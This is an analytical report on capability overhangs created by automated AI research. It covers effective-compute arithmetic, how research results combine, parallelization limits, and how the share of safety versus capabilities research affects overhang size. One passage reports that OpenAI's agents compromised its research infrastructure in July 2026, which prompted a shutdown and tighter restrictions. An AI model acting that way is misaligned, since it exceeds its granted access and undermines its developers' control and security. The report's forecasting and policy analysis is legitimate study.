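# Capability overhangs from automated AI research, and the risk of a race if the results leak

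## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what developers could soon build with the knowledge and resources they already have. This gap has become a practical concern because AI systems now do some AI research, and a laboratory that uses them this way can accumulate results faster than it applies those results to the systems it runs. Anyone who judged such a laboratory by its products would underestimate what it could build a few months later.

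The gap has two parts. Algorithmic overhang comes from algorithmic insights that no running system yet uses. An algorithmic insight is a research result (a technique, method or piece of design know-how) that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to build or run. Compute overhang comes from existing computing power that nobody is using to train or run the strongest possible system. Either part can exist alone. A team with tested but unused methods and no free chips has only an algorithmic overhang. A company that has just doubled its number of chips, but knows no better methods than those in its present model, has only a compute overhang.

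### From spare chips to unused results

The early discussion was about hardware. In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave a talk on what would follow if software turned out to be the last obstacle to human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarized their conclusion that an early breakthrough would probably unfold more slowly and predictably than a late one. The intuition is that computers keep getting cheaper while the software problem stays open, so a late solution arrives when there is far more hardware to run it on. A blog post, *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), called this extra hardware a "hardware overhang" and quoted a forecast that the first AI would probably run on a computer at least "several orders of magnitude" faster than it needed.

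AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry in a research group's wiki on AI forecasting, defines the term more neatly as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. One such system would then quickly become many. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, from the wiki of an online forum where much of this debate took place, focuses instead on algorithms, and says an overhang arises when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The term's meaning has broadened enough that one later post filed under LessWrong's entry is titled *Taboo "compute overhang"*.

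"Capability overhang" covers both meanings, and the difference matters here. In the 2010 picture, the chips were available before the software. In a laboratory with automated research, the software can sit unused until somebody decides to train a new system with it.

### Measuring the gap

The usual yardstick is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

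C = A × T

Here T is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the calculations, A doubles, which helps the developer as much as having twice as many chips. In an older example from outside AI, computers solved a benchmark production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, according to a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited in LessWrong's entry. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

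Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, has used data on past models to estimate how fast A grows for modern AI. Its data on language models from 2012 to 2023 showed growth of about threefold a year, so each year a developer needed roughly a third of the compute to reach the same performance. People did nearly all the research in that period, and coding agents barely existed. In December 2025 Epoch put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a very wide range, from 1 (no progress) to 50. This estimate is a better guide to recent conditions, though it too predates the automation of 2026.

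The same formula gives a rough size for an overhang. Write A₀ and T₀ for the efficiency and training compute behind the system that is running now, and A₁ and T₁ for the best methods and the most compute its developer could bring to a new one. The overhang, as a multiple of effective compute, is

(A₁ / A₀) × (T₁ / T₀)

The first fraction is the algorithmic part and the second is the compute part. Suppose a laboratory leaves its system unchanged for a year while its knowledge grows threefold. Its algorithmic overhang is then 3, or 6 at the sixfold rate. After two years it is 9 or 36, and if the laboratory has also doubled the chips it could use for training, the total overhang is 18 or 72. These estimates are generous because they treat a whole field's progress as one laboratory's and count separate results as if they combined in a single system without loss, which they often do not. A tenfold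 gain in effective compute also does not make a system ten times as capable, since effective compute measures what goes into a system and gives little direct information about what the system can do.

### The loop, and where it can stop

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Writers differ widely in how strictly they use the phrase. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from AI that helps a little with mostly human research to AI that does all the work, including cases where the gains soon fade. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves it for AI that can independently help create more capable successors. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company says it has not reached that point.

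The mathematics of the loop is short, and it bears directly on overhangs. Economists model the growth of knowledge with an equation that Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β, which is above zero, for the way good ideas get harder to find. When AI systems do the research, labour itself depends on efficiency: better algorithms run more or faster AI researchers on the same chips. With R for the computing power that the laboratory devotes to research, L = R × A. (Ord writes C for this quantity, but he means plain computing power, where C above is effective compute.) Putting this into the equation gives

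dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A exceeds 1 and progress is faster than exponential, even with R fixed. If λ is smaller, each round of improvement contributes too little to sustain the growth rate.

Now suppose the laboratory also freezes the model that its AI researchers run on. L stops growing and the first equation applies again. Its exponent, 1 − β, is below 1, so knowledge grows more slowly than an exponential. If the laboratory instead lets its AI researchers upgrade themselves, its stock of results can compound, although in either case it could truthfully say that it has not changed its product.

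Ord himself emphasises generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. In his model, a runaway to infinity in finite time requires generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training takes up a large part of that time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* analyses whether software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. It identifies two major obstacles: the months that each new generation may spend in training, and the limited computing power for experiments. Forethought's researchers think that developers could plausibly work around both.

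A lab can also find a result before it uses it in that training step. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An AI system can do any of this without changing the model that customers use. OpenAI's account of automation in its own laboratory, *Research acceleration* (2026), adds the job of integrating successful ideas into a core training run. An algorithmic overhang grows whenever labs find successful ideas faster than they integrate them into training runs.

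### How far automation has gone

In this report, automated AI research means research in which AI systems do most or all of the work of proposing, coding, running and judging experiments. AI laboratories say they have not reached this point yet, and most of the evidence on this comes from the laboratories themselves.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5. About 30,000 agents (AI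 systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The jump from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today reports that the company concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI-generated work carries risks. The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure how fast research moves. If that quarter of the work was never a bottleneck, research as a whole may speed up only a little.

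OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher days. Its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets that number as a measure of how much work people hand over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's other figures support this reading. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The figure closest to a measure of accumulated results is the number of experiments per active experimenter,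 which reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown considerably.

Outsiders have had trouble turning such numbers into a rate of progress. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and warned that surveys of this kind rarely yield well-calibrated answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also faults the report for missing the possibility that research speeds up substantially before full automation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), from the think tank IFP, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but much less understanding of how far this will accelerate capabilities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop whose participants split between those who expected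 rapid progress to very advanced systems and those who expected an early plateau. Because the two camps start from different assumptions about how research works, each may be able to accommodate the same new evidence, so better data may not settle the disagreement.

### A laboratory that holds still

Suppose that in January a laboratory stops changing the AI system it offers customers, perhaps because it doubts that it could control a stronger one. Its AI researchers keep proposing ideas, testing them on small models and recording what they find. By the following January, customers still have the same system, but the laboratory has a year of results that nobody has used to train a large model.

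Some of the work may be capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. If the laboratory allowed only safety research, the overhang would depend on spillover, which is capability gain that comes as a by-product of research done for another purpose. Current practice is far from that restriction. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion, for safety work. The company considers these estimates conservative.

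Part of this scenario happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, and restored it under tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment, while some other research continued. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on its new Astra model because of possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, by OpenAI's count, the share of training chips that went to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline. The episode was brief, and chip allocations don't measure discoveries, but it suggests that the imaginary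 laboratory's behaviour would not be unusual.

A capability overhang, meaning a model that a company has yet to build, is easy to confuse with a hidden capability, meaning a powerful model that the company already runs in secret. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected developers increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected those models to stay internal. The public sees the same thing whether a model is hidden or not yet built, and Toner and colleagues warn that acceleration inside a company could remain almost invisible until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it.

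### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about the laboratory that holds still has four steps.

1. Results accumulate. AI researchers produce usable insights faster than the laboratory builds them into its systems. The main doubt concerns computing power: AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* considered a 900-fold increase in research labour and still expected experiments to be a bottleneck, though they thought AI could extract far more insight from the same chips.

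2. The results can be combined fast. Once the laboratory decides to move, it can turn its files into a much stronger system in less time than the original research took.

3. The results can get out. A thief might copy a document that describes a method, or the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and fit in a file. An employee might talk. Some of the people whom Field and colleagues interviewed also raised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

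4. Their getting out starts a race. The laboratory's restraint rests on its lead, the time a follower would need to reach its present level. If a rival acquires the unused results, the lead may shrink from years to months, and the laboratory has a reason to build at once what it had chosen not to build.

Each step can fail even if the others hold. Results might accumulate but combine too poorly to help a thief much. They might combine well for the people who found them but be nearly useless to a rival without the chips or the experience to apply them. And a laboratory that learned of a theft could still judge that its lead was large enough to wait.

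## How separate research results are combined into a stronger system

A stock of research results strengthens a system only if the results still work on a large model and when combined with one another. Developers test for both in stages, and each stage costs more than the one before.

### From an idea to a trained model

The first test is usually a small experiment. A researcher changes one part of a tiny model, trains it and compares it with an unchanged copy. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-tested improvements to language models from 2012 to 2023 on networks of at most 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The five AI company researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 said that programming tends to take longer than training at this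 size. AI that writes code quickly can therefore greatly increase the number of tests. Many ideas fail at this stage, but testing them takes little computing power.

Researchers test a surviving idea on a series of larger models, looking for a smooth trend that predicts how it will perform at full size. One outside guess is that developers want to see a method work with at least about a hundredth of the final run's compute before they trust it. Some methods help small models but hurt large ones. Others look useless on small models but would help large ones, and wrongly rejecting these is harder to notice. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, in which case a laboratory with only small models would have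 discarded it.

These tests take up most of a developer's research computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that did not contribute directly to a public product.

Integration comes next, and a method that worked well on its own can fail at this step. If one method needs a model's internal values in a particular numerical format and another gets its speed from keeping them in a different one, engineers must drop one method or redesign both. Unsuitable settings can also make a good method fail. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with an older training method, stochastic gradient descent,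 when they used more than 128 examples at a time. Yet other researchers had already found settings that bring the older method's performance close to its successor's. The claim that a laboratory could quickly combine a year of results depends heavily on how long integration takes, but public data on this are scarce.

The next step is the full training run, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates can take three months or more. Errors at this stage are expensive, and a developer that has introduced twenty changes at once may struggle to tell which one caused a problem. The run produces a model that predicts text well. Post-training, which includes practice on worked examples and reinforcement learning, turns it into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. A method can pass every earlier test and still help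 less than expected after post-training, because better text prediction does not improve every useful ability equally.

### Changes that skip the long run

A new network design or mixture of training data takes effect only when a developer trains a model from scratch, starting with pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Developers can apply post-training changes to an existing model. Inference-time changes alter how a model runs without changing its parameters, for example by giving it longer to reason or better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and check its work. A laboratory can often make post-training and inference-time changes in days or weeks.

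One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with further training, uses a small fraction of a company's compute and that skilled people are the scarcer input. Automated researchers could therefore produce many specialised versions of one model. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training of the same model as a way to avoid long training runs, though they say that nobody knows how far it can go.

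The gains can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional language models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. Reasoning models also cost the developer much more each time someone uses them, which offsets part of the gain.

An old model also limits what post-training can do. If human feedback would have done little for GPT-2, some of the post-training results in a laboratory's files may do little for its frozen model and become useful only after a new pretraining run.

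### Ten findings, multiplied

The following numbers are an illustration, with no real laboratory behind them. Suppose a developer holds ten findings, each of which cuts the compute for a training run by 20%. The first leaves 80% of the original bill. The second takes 20% off what remains, which leaves 64%, and all ten leave about 11%. In terms of algorithmic efficiency, each finding multiplies A by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so together they give

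1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

This assumes that the findings do not interfere with one another. Two of them might fix the same inefficiency, in which case the second adds little once the first is in place. If overlap removes half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the combined gain falls from a factor of 9.3 to its square root, about 3. This is the same gain as if five of the ten findings had their full effect and the other five had none.

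If progress is threefold a year, a factor of 9.3 equals about two years of progress and a factor of 3 equals about one year. At Epoch's more recent sixfold rate, the same factors equal about fifteen months and seven and a half months. At either rate, ten modest findings could together produce a noticeable jump, even though none would attract much attention alone.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how well such gains multiply. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard before the Transformer. When they made all the changes at once, the improvement was 7.9-fold, or about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. If the ten findings overlapped to the same degree,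 their combined improvement would be about 4.5-fold, equal to about sixteen months of progress at the threefold rate.

The two-thirds figure is probably optimistic for a collection of untried results, because the components in the experiment had been used together for years and developers had presumably abandoned the ones that didn't work well together. But the experiment covers only one set of changes on very small models, so the figure could be wrong in either direction elsewhere.

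It also matters whether the findings all improve the same part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary parts whose costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two parts each account for half the cost, making one a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost only by about half, because the other part still costs the same. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level programs that run on the chips already reach 50% of their maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

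Automated research may well produce lopsided results of this sort. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take long experiments to judge. They predict growth spurts, in which progress jumps and then stalls until AI can also improve the part that holds everything back. A laboratory could file thousands of valid results and find that most of them speed up something that is no longer the main bottleneck.

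### Gains that appear only at scale

So far each finding has had one fixed value, such as 1.25. Gundlach and colleagues' central result is that the largest gains in recent AI history had no fixed value. By an earlier estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested. They think much of the missing gain comes from methods that become more valuable as compute grows.

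Their main example is the Transformer. A model's error falls as training compute T rises, roughly according to

L − E = a × T^(−α)

where L is the error, E is a floor that no method can get below, a is a constant and α sets how quickly the error falls. If two methods share the same α, the better one saves the same fraction of compute at every size. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those values the Transformer's advantage grows as T to the power 0.28, so that it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The combined changes that were worth 7.9 times at one level of accuracy were worth 29 times at a higher one.

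A second large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data, which required no new component. Developers had been following advice from 2020 that favoured model size too heavily. Correcting it made little difference to small models but a growing difference to large ones. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers and a factor of 3.7 to the better balance. They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes they tested helped by less than a factor of two, and as a group these changes showed almost no dependence on scale.

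The total comes from a long extrapolation and is sensitive to measurement error. If the gap between the two values of α is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. The two big shifts account for most of the gain across that range, so the general pattern is more reliable than the total. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning.

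As a laboratory accumulates small-scale results, its most valuable finding may therefore look minor. Some methods might even lower performance on small models while raising it on large ones. As a result, the laboratory may not know how large its own algorithmic overhang is.

Cunningham and colleagues work out the consequences for theory in an appendix. They begin with the conventional formula, their equation 6, which has the same form as the yardstick for effective compute:

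C = A × T

They set beside it an extreme alternative, equation 7:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this appendix C stands for an index of capabilities. The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help for as long as A is below T. Beyond that point they add nothing until the developer has more compute. With invented units in which A and T both start at 10, the two formulas give:

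| Situation | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Better algorithms only | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| More compute only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the second formula, a laboratory that improves its algorithms tenfold but gains no chips gets no increase in C. If it then obtains ten times the compute, C rises a hundredfold in one step. Scale dependence therefore makes an overhang smaller for a developer with fixed computing power, and more abrupt for one that keeps adding chips while its model stays the same. The formula for the size of an overhang does not show this difference because it multiplies an algorithmic part by a compute part.

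Nobody claims that equation 7 describes real AI systems, but Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that equation 6 is wrong, which seems too strong for results from such small models. The Cunningham paper also replies to the pessimistic reading by suggesting that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up. A developer with little compute has no incentive to look for a method that helps only at enormous scale, and could not confirm that it worked. If chips stopped arriving, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The conjecture is reasonable, but no frontier developer has yet had to test it for long.

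### Dividing the work and putting it back together

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why adding AI researchers may not speed up research in proportion to their number. If two teams discover the same algorithm, they have produced only one algorithm, whereas two identical factories make twice as many goods as one. More researchers speed up research only if somebody can divide it into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

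Standard growth models discount for duplicated effort with an exponent, λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ to three quarters, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Each doubling has the same effect however many researchers there already are, so the model implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. In a note that credits Trammell, the paper suggests that, more realistically, a growing workforce takes the easily divided tasks first and each additional researcher finds less to do.

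Trammell's model adds parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows people or machines to divide, coordinate and integrate research. Effective research is then the smaller of the raw research inputs and the amount of those inputs that the available parallelization technology can absorb. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they must identify improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test in parallel, but someone would have to build it first.

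Progress after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of effective researchers, the conventional forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell argues that historical data on AI efficiency cannot show which case applies, because researchers have usually been scarcer than ways of using them.

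Two features of AI research keep the ceiling in place. First, each step of a training run uses the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the minimum time a run takes. Second, researchers must avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

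There is a little direct evidence. *AgentRxiv* (2025) tested three automated laboratories working in parallel. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory, but they cost $279.60 rather than $92.00 and did some redundant work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while returns to human labour persisted for longer. That test varied the agents' budget and relies on a single agent run. Trammell proposes a more relevant test that would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and a fixed deadline, to see when additional agents start to duplicate work and whether better coordination tools change that point.

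Duplicated work slows the growth of an overhang's stock of results, and the need to combine those results limits how quickly a laboratory can use them. Much of the combining is hard to split up, because adding one method can change the best settings for the others. Good records would help. One of Forethought's interviewees expected AI researchers to leave well-tested code and a log of every experiment with the reasons for it, which is more than many human teams leave behind. The results of a year of automated research may therefore be easier to combine than those of a year of human research, even if they contain more repetition.

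### The wait for experiments

One of the researchers who told Forethought that experiments would remain a bottleneck said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. The five interviewees guessed that 900 times as much research labour might make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster. Under the conventional model with λ at three quarters, progress would be about 160 times faster if the extra labour consisted entirely of additional researchers. The gap suggests that the interviewees gave a lot of weight to scarce computing power and other limits that the simple model leaves out.

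The five also disagreed widely about how far small experiments can replace large ones. One expected the experimental part of a project to go 5% faster if AI researchers ran every experiment at the smallest workable scale, and another expected it to go ten times faster. Five acquaintances of the interviewers, speaking in early 2024, cannot settle the question, and later work has not settled it either. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

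A thought experiment about "slow corporations" gives a reason to doubt that compute is such a tight limit. Imagine three companies, each with ten million chip-years to spend. Normal Corporation has 4,000 researchers and engineers, one year, and ten million chips. Slow Corporation has 800 people of middling ability, one week, and 500 million chips. Automated Corporation has 200,000 researchers as good as the hundred best in the world, the equivalent of 50 years, and 200,000 chips. If only total compute mattered, the three would make equal progress. But Slow Corporation's staff would have just a week to find uses for 625,000 chips each. Supporters of the argument guess that Normal Corporation would match Slow Corporation's results in a tenth of a year or less. Automated Corporation has a similar advantage in labour over Normal Corporation, so they expect it to be at least ten times faster,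 and perhaps twenty.

The argument assumes that if having much less labour would be crippling, having much more should be a great help, unless today's ratio of labour to chips happens to be special. Critics answer that it is special because companies have built their methods around it. Slow Corporation could not complete an ordinary training run in a week, but a company that had always worked under such constraints would have developed other methods and might do far better. The contrast therefore overstates how much labour matters, they argue. Others object that a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over. Supporters accept that such duplication could waste a lot of effort, but reply that the automated researchers would also think faster, a benefit that does not depend on dividing up the work.

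A more serious objection is that total compute may be the wrong thing to hold equal, because progress may depend on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. The field's computing power has grown about ten-million-fold since 2012, but the largest models have grown too, so the number of such experiments may hardly have changed. Supporters reply that a company could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size, giving up some compute in exchange for faster learning. Critics doubt that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would have led to reasoning models, because models that small are too weak to show whether the methods work. The measurements of scale dependence support the critics, but only for some methods.

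This problem would be serious for a laboratory that continued its research but decided not to build a stronger system. If final training runs take 10% of research computing, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, cancelling them would give experiments only about a ninth more computing. The laboratory would also lose its best source of evidence about what works at full size. It would keep adding findings, but its confidence that they work together would not keep up. It could test them together in one very large run, but if the test succeeded, the laboratory would have built much of the stronger system it had decided against.

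## How the kind of research sets the size of the overhang

A laboratory that decides not to build a stronger system can still choose what its automated researchers study. If they spend a year on better training methods, it will have many results that would make its next system more capable. It should have far fewer if they spend the year learning to detect deception in existing models. On this view, an algorithmic overhang grows with the share of automated effort that goes to capabilities research.

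Writers on AI policy assume this more often than they state it. The clearest version is an equation in an economic model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides a laboratory's computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and has capability advance at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the level of capability, K is total computing power and x is the share of it that goes to capabilities research. The function φ(F) accounts for better models doing better research, and ε sets how strongly extra computing power speeds up that research. Safety research adds to a separate stock of knowledge, outside this equation, that makes every later model less dangerous. If x is zero, capability does not grow, however much safety research the laboratory does.

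The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on a similar idea in Plan A, its proposal for a joint US–Chinese regime to slow AI development. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. They then spend roughly ten years using those systems to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In the discussion beneath *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project explains that the plan lets computing power grow but tightly limits algorithmic progress because algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. IFP proposes that if automated research crossed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous work into safety research or new uses for existing models. These proposals all assume that policy can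 change the direction of research, but none includes an estimate of how much smaller the overhang would be.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers:

yearly growth of the stock = a × [s + (1 − s) × k]

The stock is the laboratory's collection of results that raise capabilities, measured in years of progress at the pre-automation pace. The baseline, a, is how many of these years automated research would add in one calendar year if all of it aimed at capabilities. The capabilities share, s, is the fraction of research that does aim at capabilities, and the rest is safety research. The spillover rate, k, is the capability gain from a unit of safety research as a fraction of the gain from a unit of capabilities research.

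If a = 4 and k = 0.1, a laboratory that does only capabilities research adds 4 years of progress, one that spends a fifth of its effort on capabilities adds 1.12 years, and one that does only safety research adds 0.4 years. If algorithmic efficiency triples in an ordinary year, these gains multiply it by 81, 3.4 and 1.6. Anthropic spends about 12% of its AI-driven research computing on safety. If all the rest went to capabilities, the model would give about 3.6 years of progress.

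The model leaves out diminishing returns, which have a large effect here. It assumes that removing four fifths of the effort removes four fifths of the progress, but the first researchers to leave a crowded field may be the ones whose work duplicated somebody else's. Gan sets ε at one half, so a laboratory that cuts its capabilities computing to a quarter still makes progress half as fast. Raising the whole bracket to a power would roughly correct for this, using either Gan's one half or the three quarters that growth models use for duplicated effort.

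| Capabilities share, s | Simple model | Power of 3/4 | Power of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.2 | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 0 | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |

In the last column, a year of nothing but safety research still adds more than an ordinary year of capability progress. Switching to safety still helps, but much less than the simple model implies. Returns also diminish over time, because a laboratory that works only on capabilities reaches the hard problems sooner, and this reduces the benefit of switching further.

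The model also counts results the laboratory has already used, which are no longer part of the overhang. A laboratory that works only on capabilities but builds every result into its product within weeks may have a smaller overhang than a cautious one that spends a fifth of its effort on capabilities and has kept the same AI model for two years. The share of effort spent on capabilities therefore predicts the size of the overhang only among laboratories that use their results at similar rates.

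Total effort matters as well. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original research path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. A promise to keep capabilities research below a fixed share of computing power therefore weakens every month.

The choice of research also does nothing about spare chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes an illustrative scenario in which two rival countries pause capabilities research and continue safety research. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it broke the agreement. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have so many more chips. Gan does not present these figures as estimates of any real country's position. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a similar objection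 to Plan A from Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster. He calls the extra computing power "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it to capabilities research if the rules broke down.

### Safety research that made systems more able

The value of k is the weakest part of the model because nobody has measured it. It matters most for the laboratories that try hardest to avoid an overhang. When s is 0.2, safety research contributes more to the stock than capabilities research once k exceeds 0.25. Past cases give some idea of whether k could plausibly be that high.

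Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of a large spillover. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form in 2017, partly as safety work, because people can often recognise good behaviour they could not define in code. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model almost certainly knew less, but it was much better at doing what the user asked. A safety technique had thus produced a gain that a developer might otherwise have sought by training a far larger model.

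How much of that gain counts as spillover depends on what would have happened without the safety research. Companies wanted models that followed instructions, and fine-tuning on worked examples would have partly achieved this. If they would have found something equally good a year later, the safety researchers brought the gain forward by a year. That year still matters because an overhang is sensitive to timing, but its effect is smaller than the whole difference between the two models.

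Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has had a weaker effect on capabilities so far. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue a pattern by finding an earlier instance of it in the text. The designers of H3, an alternative to the Transformer, then used a small test based on this behaviour to find what their own kind of network could not do. This helped them improve the design, but H3 did not displace the Transformer. Interpretability could still occasionally produce a large gain, even if its average effect is small. For example, if researchers found out why a model fails at long tasks, the explanation would probably suggest a remedy.

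Oversight methods may have the highest spillover. They help people or weaker AI systems judge a stronger system's work when they could not have done it themselves, and the same judgements can serve as a reward in training. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* says that capability growth could be held back if progress on checkable tasks, such as mathematics, fails to transfer to messy tasks with no clear answer. A reliable oversight method would make more of those messy tasks checkable, and so weaken this possible limit on capabilities research.

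In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave an open safety problem to its own models, which proposed and tested hypotheses. Fist and Khan report that the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with each side working for five to seven days. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment as work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and has to outperform it. If so, the percentages probably measure how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability each side closed.

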